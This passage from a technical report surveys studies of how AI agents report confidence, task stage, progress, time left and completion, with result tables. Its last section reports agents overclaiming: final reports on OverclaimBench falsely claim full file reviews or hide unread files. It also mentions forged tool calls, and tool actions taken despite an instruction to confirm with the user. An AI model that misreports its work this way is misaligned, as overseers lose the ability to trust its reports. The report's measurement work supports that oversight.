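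Hathidara found the same problem in recorded runs from three environments, where only the pooled version was possible because each task had one attempt. A simple predictor using only step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. An agent trained to forecast its own success scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, so its confidence beat the simple predictor only in the third environment. Step number is a fair baseline because a supervisor always knows it, and a report is worth collecting only if it adds information. Adding a run's final length to a predictor based on step number raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65 on HotpotQA, but final length is not a fair baseline because nobody knows it during the run.

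Pooling steps also distorts the gap. The untrained ALFWorld agent's gap was 28 points over the first three steps and 42 over all steps, even though its mean confidence was about 48% in both cases. The gap grew because failed runs were much longer than successful ones. About 20% of runs succeeded, but they contributed only 6% of all steps. Counting each run once per checkpoint and carrying finished runs forward avoids this.

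The direction of the length effect needs checking in each dataset. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but the relationship often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task.

Within-task comparisons also need repeated attempts, and many tasks will still contribute nothing. If each of r attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes is

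1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten. Only 20 of the 128 ALFWorld tasks had both outcomes, so the within-task figures in the table are imprecise.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Some agents report confidence in each action rather than in the whole run. It is tempting to multiply these numbers to get the chance that everything succeeds, but Lin and colleagues show that this can fail even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a run has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and needs both to succeed. If one coin toss decides both steps, they succeed or fail together, and the run succeeds half the time. If heads makes the first succeed and tails the second, the run never succeeds. The product is 25% in both cases. For step success rates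 p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between the two outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In ALFWorld runs by another model, Qwen3.5-9B, a planning program could check whether each step had moved the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first twenty steps gives an estimate that 49% of runs would have no bad step among them, but 62% had none. The estimate was too low because bad steps clustered in the same runs.

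Overconfidence in the individual steps, by contrast, makes the product too high, and this can be the larger error. In a companion experiment, a model answered chains of four mathematics questions. The product of its stated confidences averaged 84%, but it got all four right only 42% of the time. Multiplying its actual success rates on the individual questions would have given 37%.

Step confidence may also be unrelated to the outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot arm moving with nothing in its gripper. Its training data may show the gripper opening and closing at random, so the robot has low confidence in either action, but the choice doesn't affect the task. In other cases an agent makes a real mistake and then repairs it. A team that wants to estimate the chance of final success should therefore ask for that estimate directly and score it against the final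 outcome.

### Resampling whole tasks

The curves need error bars, which will be much too narrow if the team treats each report as independent. All the reports in a run share one outcome, and runs of the same task share its difficulty. Suppose there are 50 tasks with four runs each and 100 reports per run, and half the runs succeed. Treating the 20,000 reports as independent gives the success rate a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. If the four runs of a task always end the same way, there are only 50 independent outcomes, and the standard error is 7 percentage points.

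The usual solution is a *bootstrap* over tasks. The team draws 50 tasks at random from its 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs and reports for each. It recomputes both curves from this sample, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results at each checkpoint gives the error bar. If the analysis includes a fitted model, such as a predictor based on step number, the team must refit it for every sample. On the HotpotQA runs, refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the two fitted predictors that mattered most to the comparison.

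To test for drift, the team should compute the difference between an early and a late checkpoint within each sample, rather than check whether their error bars overlap. Carrying finished runs forward gives both checkpoints the same outcomes, which cancel in the difference. The team may then be able to establish that confidence drifts by 10 points even when it knows the gap at each checkpoint only to within 14 points.

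## Stated confidence during a run, and whether optimism comes early

In three studies, dating from December 2025 to August 2026, agents estimated their chance of success at several points in each run. Two found that overconfidence was greatest early on, although in one of these the optimism returned once there was finished work to judge. The third found that several models grew more overconfident as they worked. A team therefore can't assume that an agent's first estimates are its most inflated, and has to measure the agent it uses.

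### Opposite results on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut reported the growing overconfidence in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025). They gave ten models, counting some twice (with and without a reasoning phase), 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a known fault in a real code repository. After every tool call, the harness showed the agent how many of its 70 calls it had used and prompted it to estimate its chance of resolving the issue with the rest. If an agent finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to call 70, so the flat-mean test applies to their curves.

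All the Claude Sonnet models failed that test. Their mean confidence rose during the run, moving further above their true success rates. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents got to know each task, and the reasoning models did no better than the others, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues had expected.

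The Sonnet models' estimates also became less useful for ranking runs. Their AUROC improved over the first calls and then fell below its starting value. Confidence rose faster in runs that went on to succeed than in runs that went on to fail, but the gap narrowed later as the failing runs caught up. A supervisor of these models would do better with an estimate from the early calls than with one from the late calls. Several Sonnet models ranked their runs significantly better when asked again after submitting their work, at which point the harness announced that tests would follow. The OpenAI models mostly improved their ranking step by step, except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on.

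In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes an average of 107 lines across four files. A second copy of the working model estimated the chance of success before the run, from the unfinished log at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps, and from the finished patch (the code changes the agent submits). The table gives the mean estimates.

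| Model | Success rate | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models lost confidence as they worked, and by the 75% mark Claude was underconfident by ten points. Up to that point, the optimism was clearly concentrated early in the run. But the estimates for the finished patch, when somebody has to decide whether to accept the work, were 34 to 55 points too high.

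Doubt in the middle of a run said little about whether the run would succeed. Kaddour and colleagues found that mean confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points throughout. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. The AUROC of its estimates went from 0.62 at the first checkpoint to 0.52 at the last, while GPT's stayed near 0.53. Only Gemini's improved, from 0.49 to 0.64. A harness that stopped every run whose estimate had dropped would have stopped runs that went on to succeed as well as runs that went on to fail.

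Some of the dip could come from aligning the runs by final length, which made the perfect forecaster in the earlier search example look too pessimistic. But the alignment can't explain the whole dip, because a perfect forecaster would have started at 27% on Claude's runs and so could not have fallen 41 points.

The estimates from before the run and from the finished patch are easier to compare, since neither depends on how long the run was. GPT's mean went from 70% to 73% and Claude's from 64% to 61%. Both nearly pass the flat-mean test, though they were 34 to 39 points off the success rate. Gemini's mean fell from 99% to 77%, so it was the only one of the three that was much more optimistic before the run than after it. Asking several models before the run would not have helped much either, because all three made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13%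 of those shared predictions were right.

A finished patch can raise confidence even when it is wrong. One task required support for a new dark-mode setting in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the run, the estimating model put the chance of success at 45% and identified the biggest risk as getting the exact name of a Chromium setting wrong, because the name couldn't be looked up. A reviewer that saw the patch found its logic sound and estimated the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

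### A smaller decline in web research

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tracked confidence through longer searches. Five open-weight models answered questions from the English and Chinese sets of hard-to-find facts described earlier, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. As mentioned earlier, mean confidence fell from 77% at the midpoint to 65% at the end. The success rate was 31%, so the gap between confidence and success shrank from 46 points to 34.

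The ECE was 0.463 at the midpoint and 0.342 at the end, nearly equal to the gap both times. That can happen only if the agents were overconfident, or exactly right, in almost every bin.

The size of the decline is less certain than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues also split their curves by outcome, and near the end confidence rose by about 15 points in successful runs and fell by about 6 in failed ones. With 31% successes, those changes average out to

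0.31 × 15 − 0.69 × 6 ≈ +0.5 points

which is almost no change, whereas the overall figures fall by 12. Other weights don't help, because no average of +15 and −6 can be lower than −6. The two sets of figures must differ in their starting points, in the runs they cover or in how they weight those runs. The starting points probably do differ. The curves for individual models compare the last ten steps with the average over the first 70% of the run, while the fall from 77% to 65% starts at the midpoint.

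The success rates also suggest that the figures use different runs or weights. The success rate is 31% for the calibration figures and 38% for the failure-detection results, which report an average failure rate of 62%. The five models' own success rates average 46%. One dataset can produce several such figures, because pooling all runs gives more influence to models and benchmarks with many runs than averaging the 15 combinations of model and benchmark does. Even with a success rate of 46%, stated confidence would be 31 points too high at the midpoint and 19 points too high at the end. The finding of overconfidence at both points therefore holds, but the 12-point decline needs to be recalculated from the individual runs.

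The agents also rated only their current step, and that rating can fall late in a search because there is less left to find. The study is therefore weaker evidence of early optimism than it appears from its headline figures.

### Why mid-run confidence predicts so little

The same study's ranking results are easier to interpret because AUROC doesn't depend on how high the confidence values are overall. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the AUROC of stated confidence was at most 0.60 at the midpoint and 0.85 at the end. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words did no better at the midpoint.

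Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. Suppose an agent is looking for a scientist who fits five clues. It spends thirty steps on one candidate and reports 85% confidence, then finds that the dates don't match and moves on to someone else. The 85% was about the rejected candidate, so it has little connection with the final answer. Once the agent has settled on its last candidate, its confidence is about the answer it will give.

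Runs on the English benchmark averaged 8.5 switches. Hard questions could produce both more switches and worse estimates without one causing the other, so Li and colleagues sorted the questions by how many of eight attempts GLM-4.7 got right. They then compared the AUROC one step before the last switch with the AUROC five steps after it.

| Question difficulty | Runs with a switch | Mean switches | AUROC before last switch | AUROC after last switch |
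|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0–2 of 8 correct) | 95% | 10.6 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium (3–5 of 8) | 86% | 7.1 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy (6–8 of 8) | 64% | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The jump appears at every level of difficulty, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But the second reading always comes later in the run than the first, and AUROC rises toward the end anyway, so timing may explain some of the jump. A stricter test would compare runs just after their last switch with runs that are equally close to finishing and made no switch. Even if the explanation is right, a harness can't use it directly, because nobody knows during the run which switch will be the last.

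The wording could also explain part of the effect. None of the three formats had the agents rate the whole run, including possible changes of direction. If they had, the estimates might have stayed more accurate after a switch.

Path switching should matter less when an agent's actions leave lasting changes. A search agent can simply drop a bad idea, but a coding agent that has rewritten five files has to keep the changes or undo them, so the state of its work halfway through predicts the outcome better. Li and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Half of the runs contained a switch, with 2.1 switches on average. The table compares AUROC for the three models that did both kinds of work, with the research figures averaged over the three benchmarks.

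| Model | Task | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Terminal | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | Terminal | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

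At the midpoint, the terminal tasks gave AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Their advantage had disappeared by the end of the run, as it should if path switching caused the difference. But there are only 89 tasks, and with one run per task and about half of them successful, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.055. The figures are also pooled, so the advantage may only mean that it is easier to see which terminal tasks are hard. The scores at 20% are already close to those at 50%, which also fits that explanation.

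The SWE-bench Pro results don't fully fit this account, because those runs were also coding and their AUROCs at the midpoint were only 0.51 to 0.64. The two sets of results may not conflict, since the SWE-bench Pro tasks were harder, the reader there was a second copy of the model, and Kaddour and colleagues give intervals of about 0.12 either way for similar scores. But the SWE-bench Pro results do show that coding work doesn't guarantee a useful estimate halfway through.

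### Later models

The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. The researchers recorded whole runs, then replayed each unfinished part to the same model, which had to estimate the remaining budget or declare the task impossible. In failed runs, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. They recognised most failures only in the last 20%.

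That result covers only failed runs, so it isn't enough to show stubborn optimism. Even a perfect forecaster looks too optimistic in those runs until the failure becomes visible, because selecting failed runs uses an outcome that nobody knew at the time. It is fairer to compare how well each model separated feasible tasks from impossible ones at the first turn and over all turns. Lin and colleagues scored this with macro-F1, which gives the two kinds of case equal weight and runs from 0% to 100%.

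| Model, on SWE-bench | First turn | All turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.6% | 35.1% |

Three models judged better when they saw more of the run, and two judged worse. Each model produced only 64 runs on this benchmark, so the small differences may be noise. As in December 2025, though, seeing more of the run did not reliably help.

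*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested even newer models, but asked them to rate their work only at the end of a run. Agents rebuilt programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests supplied the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, giving scores in the mid-90s to several runs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

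The shift from overestimates with Opus 4.8 to underestimates with Opus 5 may reflect better programming more than better self-assessment. Opus 5's programs passed 97% of the tests on average, which left almost no room to overrate them, while Opus 4.8's averaged 65%. A model that answered 85 every time would be 20 points too high with the older average and 12 points too low with the newer one. Opus 5's answers somewhat resemble this pattern: its estimate was 86 for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. When Sol and Opus 5 were used to rebuild the PHP language, both estimates were about 70, and the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

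None of these studies tracks stated confidence step by step in GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so the direction of drift in those models is unknown.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The three original studies differ in so many ways at once that comparing them can't identify a cause.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
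| Who answers | Working agent | Second copy of the model | Working agent |
| Question about | Resolving the issue in the remaining calls | Success, with a prompt to look for signs of confusion | Usefulness of the current step |
| Checkpoints | Number of tool calls | Share of final length | Share of final length |
| Mean confidence | Rises in the Sonnet models, falls in GPT-4o | Falls, then returns with the finished patch | Falls |

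**The model** is the only factor with direct evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude Sonnet models gained confidence while GPT-4o lost it, although they had the same tasks, questions and limit. The direction doesn't seem to hold across a whole model family, however, since Claude Opus 4.5 lost more confidence than any other model on SWE-bench Pro. The explanations that follow are hypotheses.

A working agent's estimates might differ from those of a second copy, because the agent can see its earlier estimates and may stick to them, while the copy starts fresh at each checkpoint. A model might also be lenient toward its own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks and found that GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, which they describe as self-preference. But Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, giving them 91% against 72% for its own. GPT's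 patches did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks, so both models may have rated them higher because they were better. Every judge was overconfident about each model's patches.

What the model can see changes sharply between the 75% mark and the end. An unfinished log is full of error messages and abandoned attempts and doesn't yet contain a working solution, while a finished patch is short and coherent and shows none of that history. A model that rates how good the material looks, instead of predicting how the run will end, would report lower confidence in the middle and higher confidence again at the end. This explanation fits the SWE-bench Pro figures well. It may also fit the Sonnet models, if they increasingly saw their own plausible code as the run went on, but nobody has tested that.

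The wording of the prompt changed at the same moment. The prompt for unfinished runs told the model to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. The prompt for finished patches asked only for the probability that the patch was correct. Some of Claude's jump from 17% to 61% could therefore come from no longer being told to look for problems. This is more plausible because telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowers the final estimates.

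**The type of task** is a popular explanation for overconfidence, with mixed support. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (January 2026) distinguishes tools that fetch evidence, such as web search, from tools that check work, such as a code interpreter. A search nearly always returns something, and the agent may mistake it for the answer. A code interpreter returns an error when the code breaks. On this account, confidence should be most inflated in web research. Yet the final gap was 34 points in web research and 34 to 55 points on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reviewers of the SWE-bench Pro patches could read files but couldn't run the code, so they never saw error messages. But the Sonnet agents on SWE-bench Verified could run code after every edit, and they still grew more overconfident.

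An agent's early confidence estimate may be mostly a default number, in which case a high default makes optimism appear to come early and a low one makes it appear to grow during the run. Hathidara asked a small Qwen2.5 agent for its confidence at the first step of 64 household tasks, with random sampling switched off. It answered exactly 50% every time, although agents of this kind succeeded on only about a fifth of such tasks. Gemini's confidence before a run averaged 99%, so it can't have varied much between tasks either.

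A team with stored runs can separate several of these explanations without running the agent again. At checkpoints a fixed number of calls apart, the team questions the model in the working agent's own context and a fresh copy given the log. Each gets a neutral question and, separately, one that mentions signs of confusion. With 100 runs and ten checkpoints per run, that makes 4,000 short replies. At the end of each run, the team puts the same neutral question to two more reviewers, one given only the patch and the other given the patch and the log. If confidence rises again only in the reviewer without the log, the missing history explains the jump. If it rises in neither, the wording of the original prompts is the more likely cause.

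## Reports of stage, share done and time left

Agents' stated confidence is usually too high, but their other reports are often too pessimistic. Partway through a task, several models report being at an earlier stage than they are, and most forecasts of running time are too long.

### Stage labels in live conversations

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* has the most detailed measurements of stage reports. In it, Wang and colleagues checked customer-service agents' stage tags against the replayed state of the environment. The table gives the share of correct tags on the phone-company tasks.

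| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | >99% | 100% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 16% | 84% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 54% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are those with the data wrapper removed.

"Mid-task" means that something has changed but the task isn't finished. Five of these models did worst at that stage, and 82–90% of their readable but wrong tags there named a stage from before the first action. The rest of those tags claimed completion too early. The typical error was therefore to understate progress, and it became more common as the work went on. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 22% in the first fifth of the mid-task stage to 7% in the last fifth. In 67% of GPT-5.5's runs with at least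 two mid-task checkpoints, every mid-task tag was wrong.

Understating progress can lead to repeated actions. If an agent reports "ready to act" after it has already issued a refund, the harness may restart the task as if nothing had changed, and the customer could get a second refund.

Some of the errors may arise because the tags overlap. An agent that has fixed one fault and is asking the customer about the next has changed something and is also gathering information, but only the first description counts as correct in the answer key. The errors were indeed concentrated in tasks with several faults. GPT-4.1 got every mid-task tag wrong in 39 of 49 runs in the picture-messaging group, where multiple faults are common, compared with 13 of 25 runs in the group about phone service. But the overlap doesn't explain the mistaken "ready to act" tags, because the instructions reserved that tag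 for when nothing had changed. GPT-6 Astra also made no mid-task errors using the same definitions.

GPT-6 Astra's errors came at the end, and they were understatements too. It never reported completion at the 18 checkpoints that followed a required handover to a human, or at 42 others where the task was complete but the customer hadn't yet written anything like "fixed" or "thanks". At the remaining 75 completed checkpoints, it was right 65 times. It seems to wait for the customer to confirm, which is reasonable in customer service, although a keyword search can't establish that this is the reason. Claude Opus 5 was similar on the 106 tasks that Wang and colleagues report for it, with 95% correct mid-task and 64% after completion.

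### Scripted checkpoints

A live conversation puts checkpoints wherever the dialogue happens to go. Wang and colleagues controlled their position in StageIF, whose 12 scripted scenarios are about scheduling and customer support. Each script stops at a chosen point and the model writes the next reply. In one, the user wants a meeting moved to Friday at 14:00 and all the participants notified. The script stops when the meeting has moved but nobody has told the participants. The correct reply says that notification comes next and ends with the tag for unfinished work. A model can fail in four ways:

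- **Acting instead of reporting:** it calls the notification tool.
- **Omission:** it says that notification comes next but leaves out the tag.
- **Malformed report:** it writes the tag incorrectly, for instance without its closing part.
- **Wrong value:** it writes a valid tag for another stage, such as "completed".

The table shows the share of fully correct replies for four of the seven models in the main test.

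| Model | Waiting for user | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.5% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |

Every model except GPT-5.5 did significantly worse before the end than at the end, with the six others dropping by 29 to 89 percentage points. Wrong values were rare, so these low scores have a different cause from the ones in live conversations. In a later batch, 48% of replies at the two middle checkpoints were tool calls, 25% had no tag, 11% had a malformed tag and 11% were correct. The tool calls broke an instruction to confirm with the user before any consequential action, but they don't show that the model had lost track of the stage.

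A follow-up test suggests that models can often identify the stage even when they leave out the tag. Asked directly to classify the stage, they chose correctly in 98% of 2,654 requests. But the right answer was "needs information" every time, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. Wrong tags were harder to correct than missing ones. When Wang and colleagues repeated the question to six models that had tagged unfinished work as completed, the models answered "completed" again in all 820 replies.

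This helps explain why the obvious remedies did little. Telling the model the true stage barely improved its score. For the six models with a significant drop, even the upper end of the confidence interval would recover at most a sixth of the drop. A reminder just before the reply reduced omissions at the middle checkpoints from 25% to 17%, but tool calls still made up about half of all replies. Turning on the reasoning phase changed scores before the end by −12.5 to +7.5 points, far less than the drop.

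Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect when, at the checkpoint where one step was done, they removed the tool for the next step and added a note that another system would handle it. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% of replies to 64.4%, averaged over nine models, although the user's task was just as unfinished as before. The tag may have meant "nothing remains for me to do", but a harness would treat it as meaning "the participants know". When a follow-up with eight models tested the two changes separately, each increased false completion. A team that splits work between agents should therefore have separate tags for "my part is finished" and "the whole task is finished".

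### How much of the material an agent has found

SeekerGym also tests reported progress. Kim and colleagues gave six models random subsets of the passages in 120 Wikipedia articles, along with each article's abstract. The models had the number of passages in each subset, but not the number in the full article, and estimated what fraction of the passages they had been given. About 90% of a model's estimates were off by no more than the error in the middle column, which Kim and colleagues use to set a margin around later estimates.

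| Model | 90% of errors within | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 38 points | Closest to the true share |
| GPT-oss-20b | 46 points | Also fairly close |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 points | Too low when nearly everything is there |
| Qwen3-235B | 56 points | Too high in the middle, accurate near the end |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 57 points | Too high at low shares |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74 points | Often near 100% when the true share is very low |

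These estimates are poor. The true shares were spread fairly evenly from 0% to 100%, so answering 50% every time would keep 90% of errors within about 45 points, and only GPT-oss-120b clearly did better than that. Four of the six models had larger squared errors than they would have had by always guessing the average share. Results on 80 survey papers about machine learning were almost the same, with no model's margin changing by more than two points.

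All six models overestimated when the true share was near zero. Some of this is unavoidable because estimates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so any error at 0% has to be upward and any error at 100% has to be downward. An agent that always reported 50% would overestimate early and underestimate late without tracking the search at all. That could explain much of GPT-4o-mini's pattern, but not Gemini's estimates that a nearly empty collection was almost complete. A team can tell these cases apart by plotting the estimates, as well as the errors, against the true share.

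Random subsets also differ from what a search agent collects. An agent finds the easy passages first and then gets stuck. The best model in SeekerGym's live searches found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages with a budget of 100 queries. If an agent's last twenty queries bring up nothing new, it may infer that little is left to find, when it has actually run out of good queries. The random subsets contain no such history, so the optimism in a live search could be larger or smaller. The models are also old or small by current standards.

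### Running time and remaining cost

A language model has no internal clock, and its speed depends on hardware and demand that it can't observe. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, most of them writing, coding and reasoning. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models guessed too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their estimates didn't correlate significantly with the real durations.

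GPT-5 seemed to base its time estimates on how difficult a task sounded. In eleven pairs where the task labelled harder finished sooner, it picked the slower task only twice. On six longer tasks with tools, forecasts were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Estimates made after a task could err in the opposite direction from forecasts. GPT-4o estimated that tasks lasting ten minutes had taken it 30 seconds.

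Newer agents do better, but still not well. In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, then ran the same tasks in separate sessions without a time limit.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
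| Average ratio of forecast to actual time | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |

The second and third rows use geometric means, so a forecast of twice the true time and one of half cancel in the third row but not in the second. Most of the error for Astra and Fable is scatter. Dividing their forecasts by 1.4 and 1.3 respectively would remove the average bias but leave individual forecasts badly wrong. Sol also has a large bias. The agents' forecasts do distinguish longer tasks from shorter ones, growing roughly in proportion to the real times.

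Timestamps helped agents estimate how long finished runs had taken. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them about 23 such runs. With a tool that returned the elapsed time, the agents' answers were almost exact. With only the ordinary session history, which contains file dates and the durations of commands, Sol was typically off by only 7%. When the researchers removed those clues, Sol was off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra and Fable by about 2.6. Short exam questions accounted for most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without those questions, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

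An agent can know how much time has passed without knowing how much work remains. Halfway through its allotted time, it may have done all of the work or almost none of it. When asked to work for a set time, Astra typically missed the target by a factor of only 1.18, a far smaller error than in its forecasts. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose logs the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish the work and then slept until the time was up.

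Neither of these studies asked for the minutes remaining partway through a run. The closest evidence is from *BAGEN*, in which Lin and colleagues told models how much of a budget they had used so far and asked them to estimate, as a range, how much more they would use. The budgets were tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in three settings, and money, weeks and storage space in a simulated warehouse. Despite knowing their past use, all five models guessed too low more often than too high in all four settings, throughout the run. Even in successful runs, the true amount fell inside a model's range at most about half the time.

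A simple calculation was sometimes as good as the model. If a warehouse run has C dollars of cost after k of its T turns, carrying on at the same rate would add

(C/k) × T − C

If $400 has been spent after four of twelve turns, this rule gives an estimate of $800 more. The models usually predicted storage space more accurately than the rule did, particularly early on, but often failed to beat it on cost. The rule only works when the total number of turns is known, and for most tasks it isn't.

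An agent can overestimate how long a task will take and still underestimate how many tokens it will use, if it writes much faster than it expects. Suppose an agent expects to write 10,000 more tokens at 20 per second, which would take 500 seconds. If it actually writes 30,000 at 200 per second, it finishes in 150 seconds. It has underestimated the tokens by a factor of three and overestimated the time by a factor of about 3.3. This could explain why agents make both errors, but it is untested, since the two studies used different models and tasks.

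### Which reports err in which direction

The table compares these reports with the measurements of stated confidence from the previous section.

| Report | Early in the run | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Usually too high | Usually too high, but rising in some models and falling in others | Usually too high |
| Stage label, older models | Mostly right | Names an earlier stage | Mostly right |
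| Stage label, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | Right for Astra | Right or nearly so | Often "unfinished" when complete |
| Share of passages found | Too high | Too high in most models | Varies by model |
| Running time | Usually too long | Not measured | Close if the log contains time clues |
| Tokens or money still needed | Too low | Too low | Too low, but less consistently |

Agents tend to be optimistic only when they report their confidence, the share found and the remaining cost. Their optimism about the share found is partly due to the limits of its scale. Their stage labels mostly understate progress, and their forecasts of running time are too long. Applying a single discount to everything an agent reports would therefore make some reports worse.

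No study has collected all of these reports from the same runs, so it is unknown whether an agent that overrates its chances of success also tends to misjudge its stage. Halfway through the database migration, an agent could report 90% confidence, tag its work "ready to act" and estimate that it needs six more hours when it will finish in two. A harness that combined these reports into one progress score could produce a plausible score even though all three were wrong, so it should store and score each report separately.

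## Claims that the work is finished or improving

An agent's final report matters more than its earlier ones, because people use it to decide whether to accept the work. In a set of demanding file reviews, more than half of the final reports were misleading about what the agent had read. In everyday coding sessions, more than a third of sampled reports contained a false or unsupported claim, though few sessions had severe cases. Agents that work in repeated cycles can also report an improvement every time, whether or not the work improved.

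### Reviews with unread files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false completion on OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five review tasks. One task is to audit a billing service's code for security problems, and another is to check a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fit in the models' context windows, and the prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks.

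A file counted as read if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs, because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. The table gives results for four of the models. The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs.

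| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All twelve | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate of the twelve models. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap, so counting only explicit false claims would have made it look the most reliable.

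For these figures, Smyth and colleagues check only whether a report describes work that the log shows the agent didn't do. They don't need to establish what the model believed when it wrote the report, as they would to call it a lie. A script lists the files the agent opened, and a language model compares that list with the report's claims about coverage. Neither has to judge the quality of the review. In the database migration, a claim to have compared every order with its fingerprint would count as an overclaim if the log contained no such comparison, even if every order were intact. "I rewrote all twenty modules" would not count, although the migration failed. The method needs a log that the agent can't alter, since some agents have forged tool calls.

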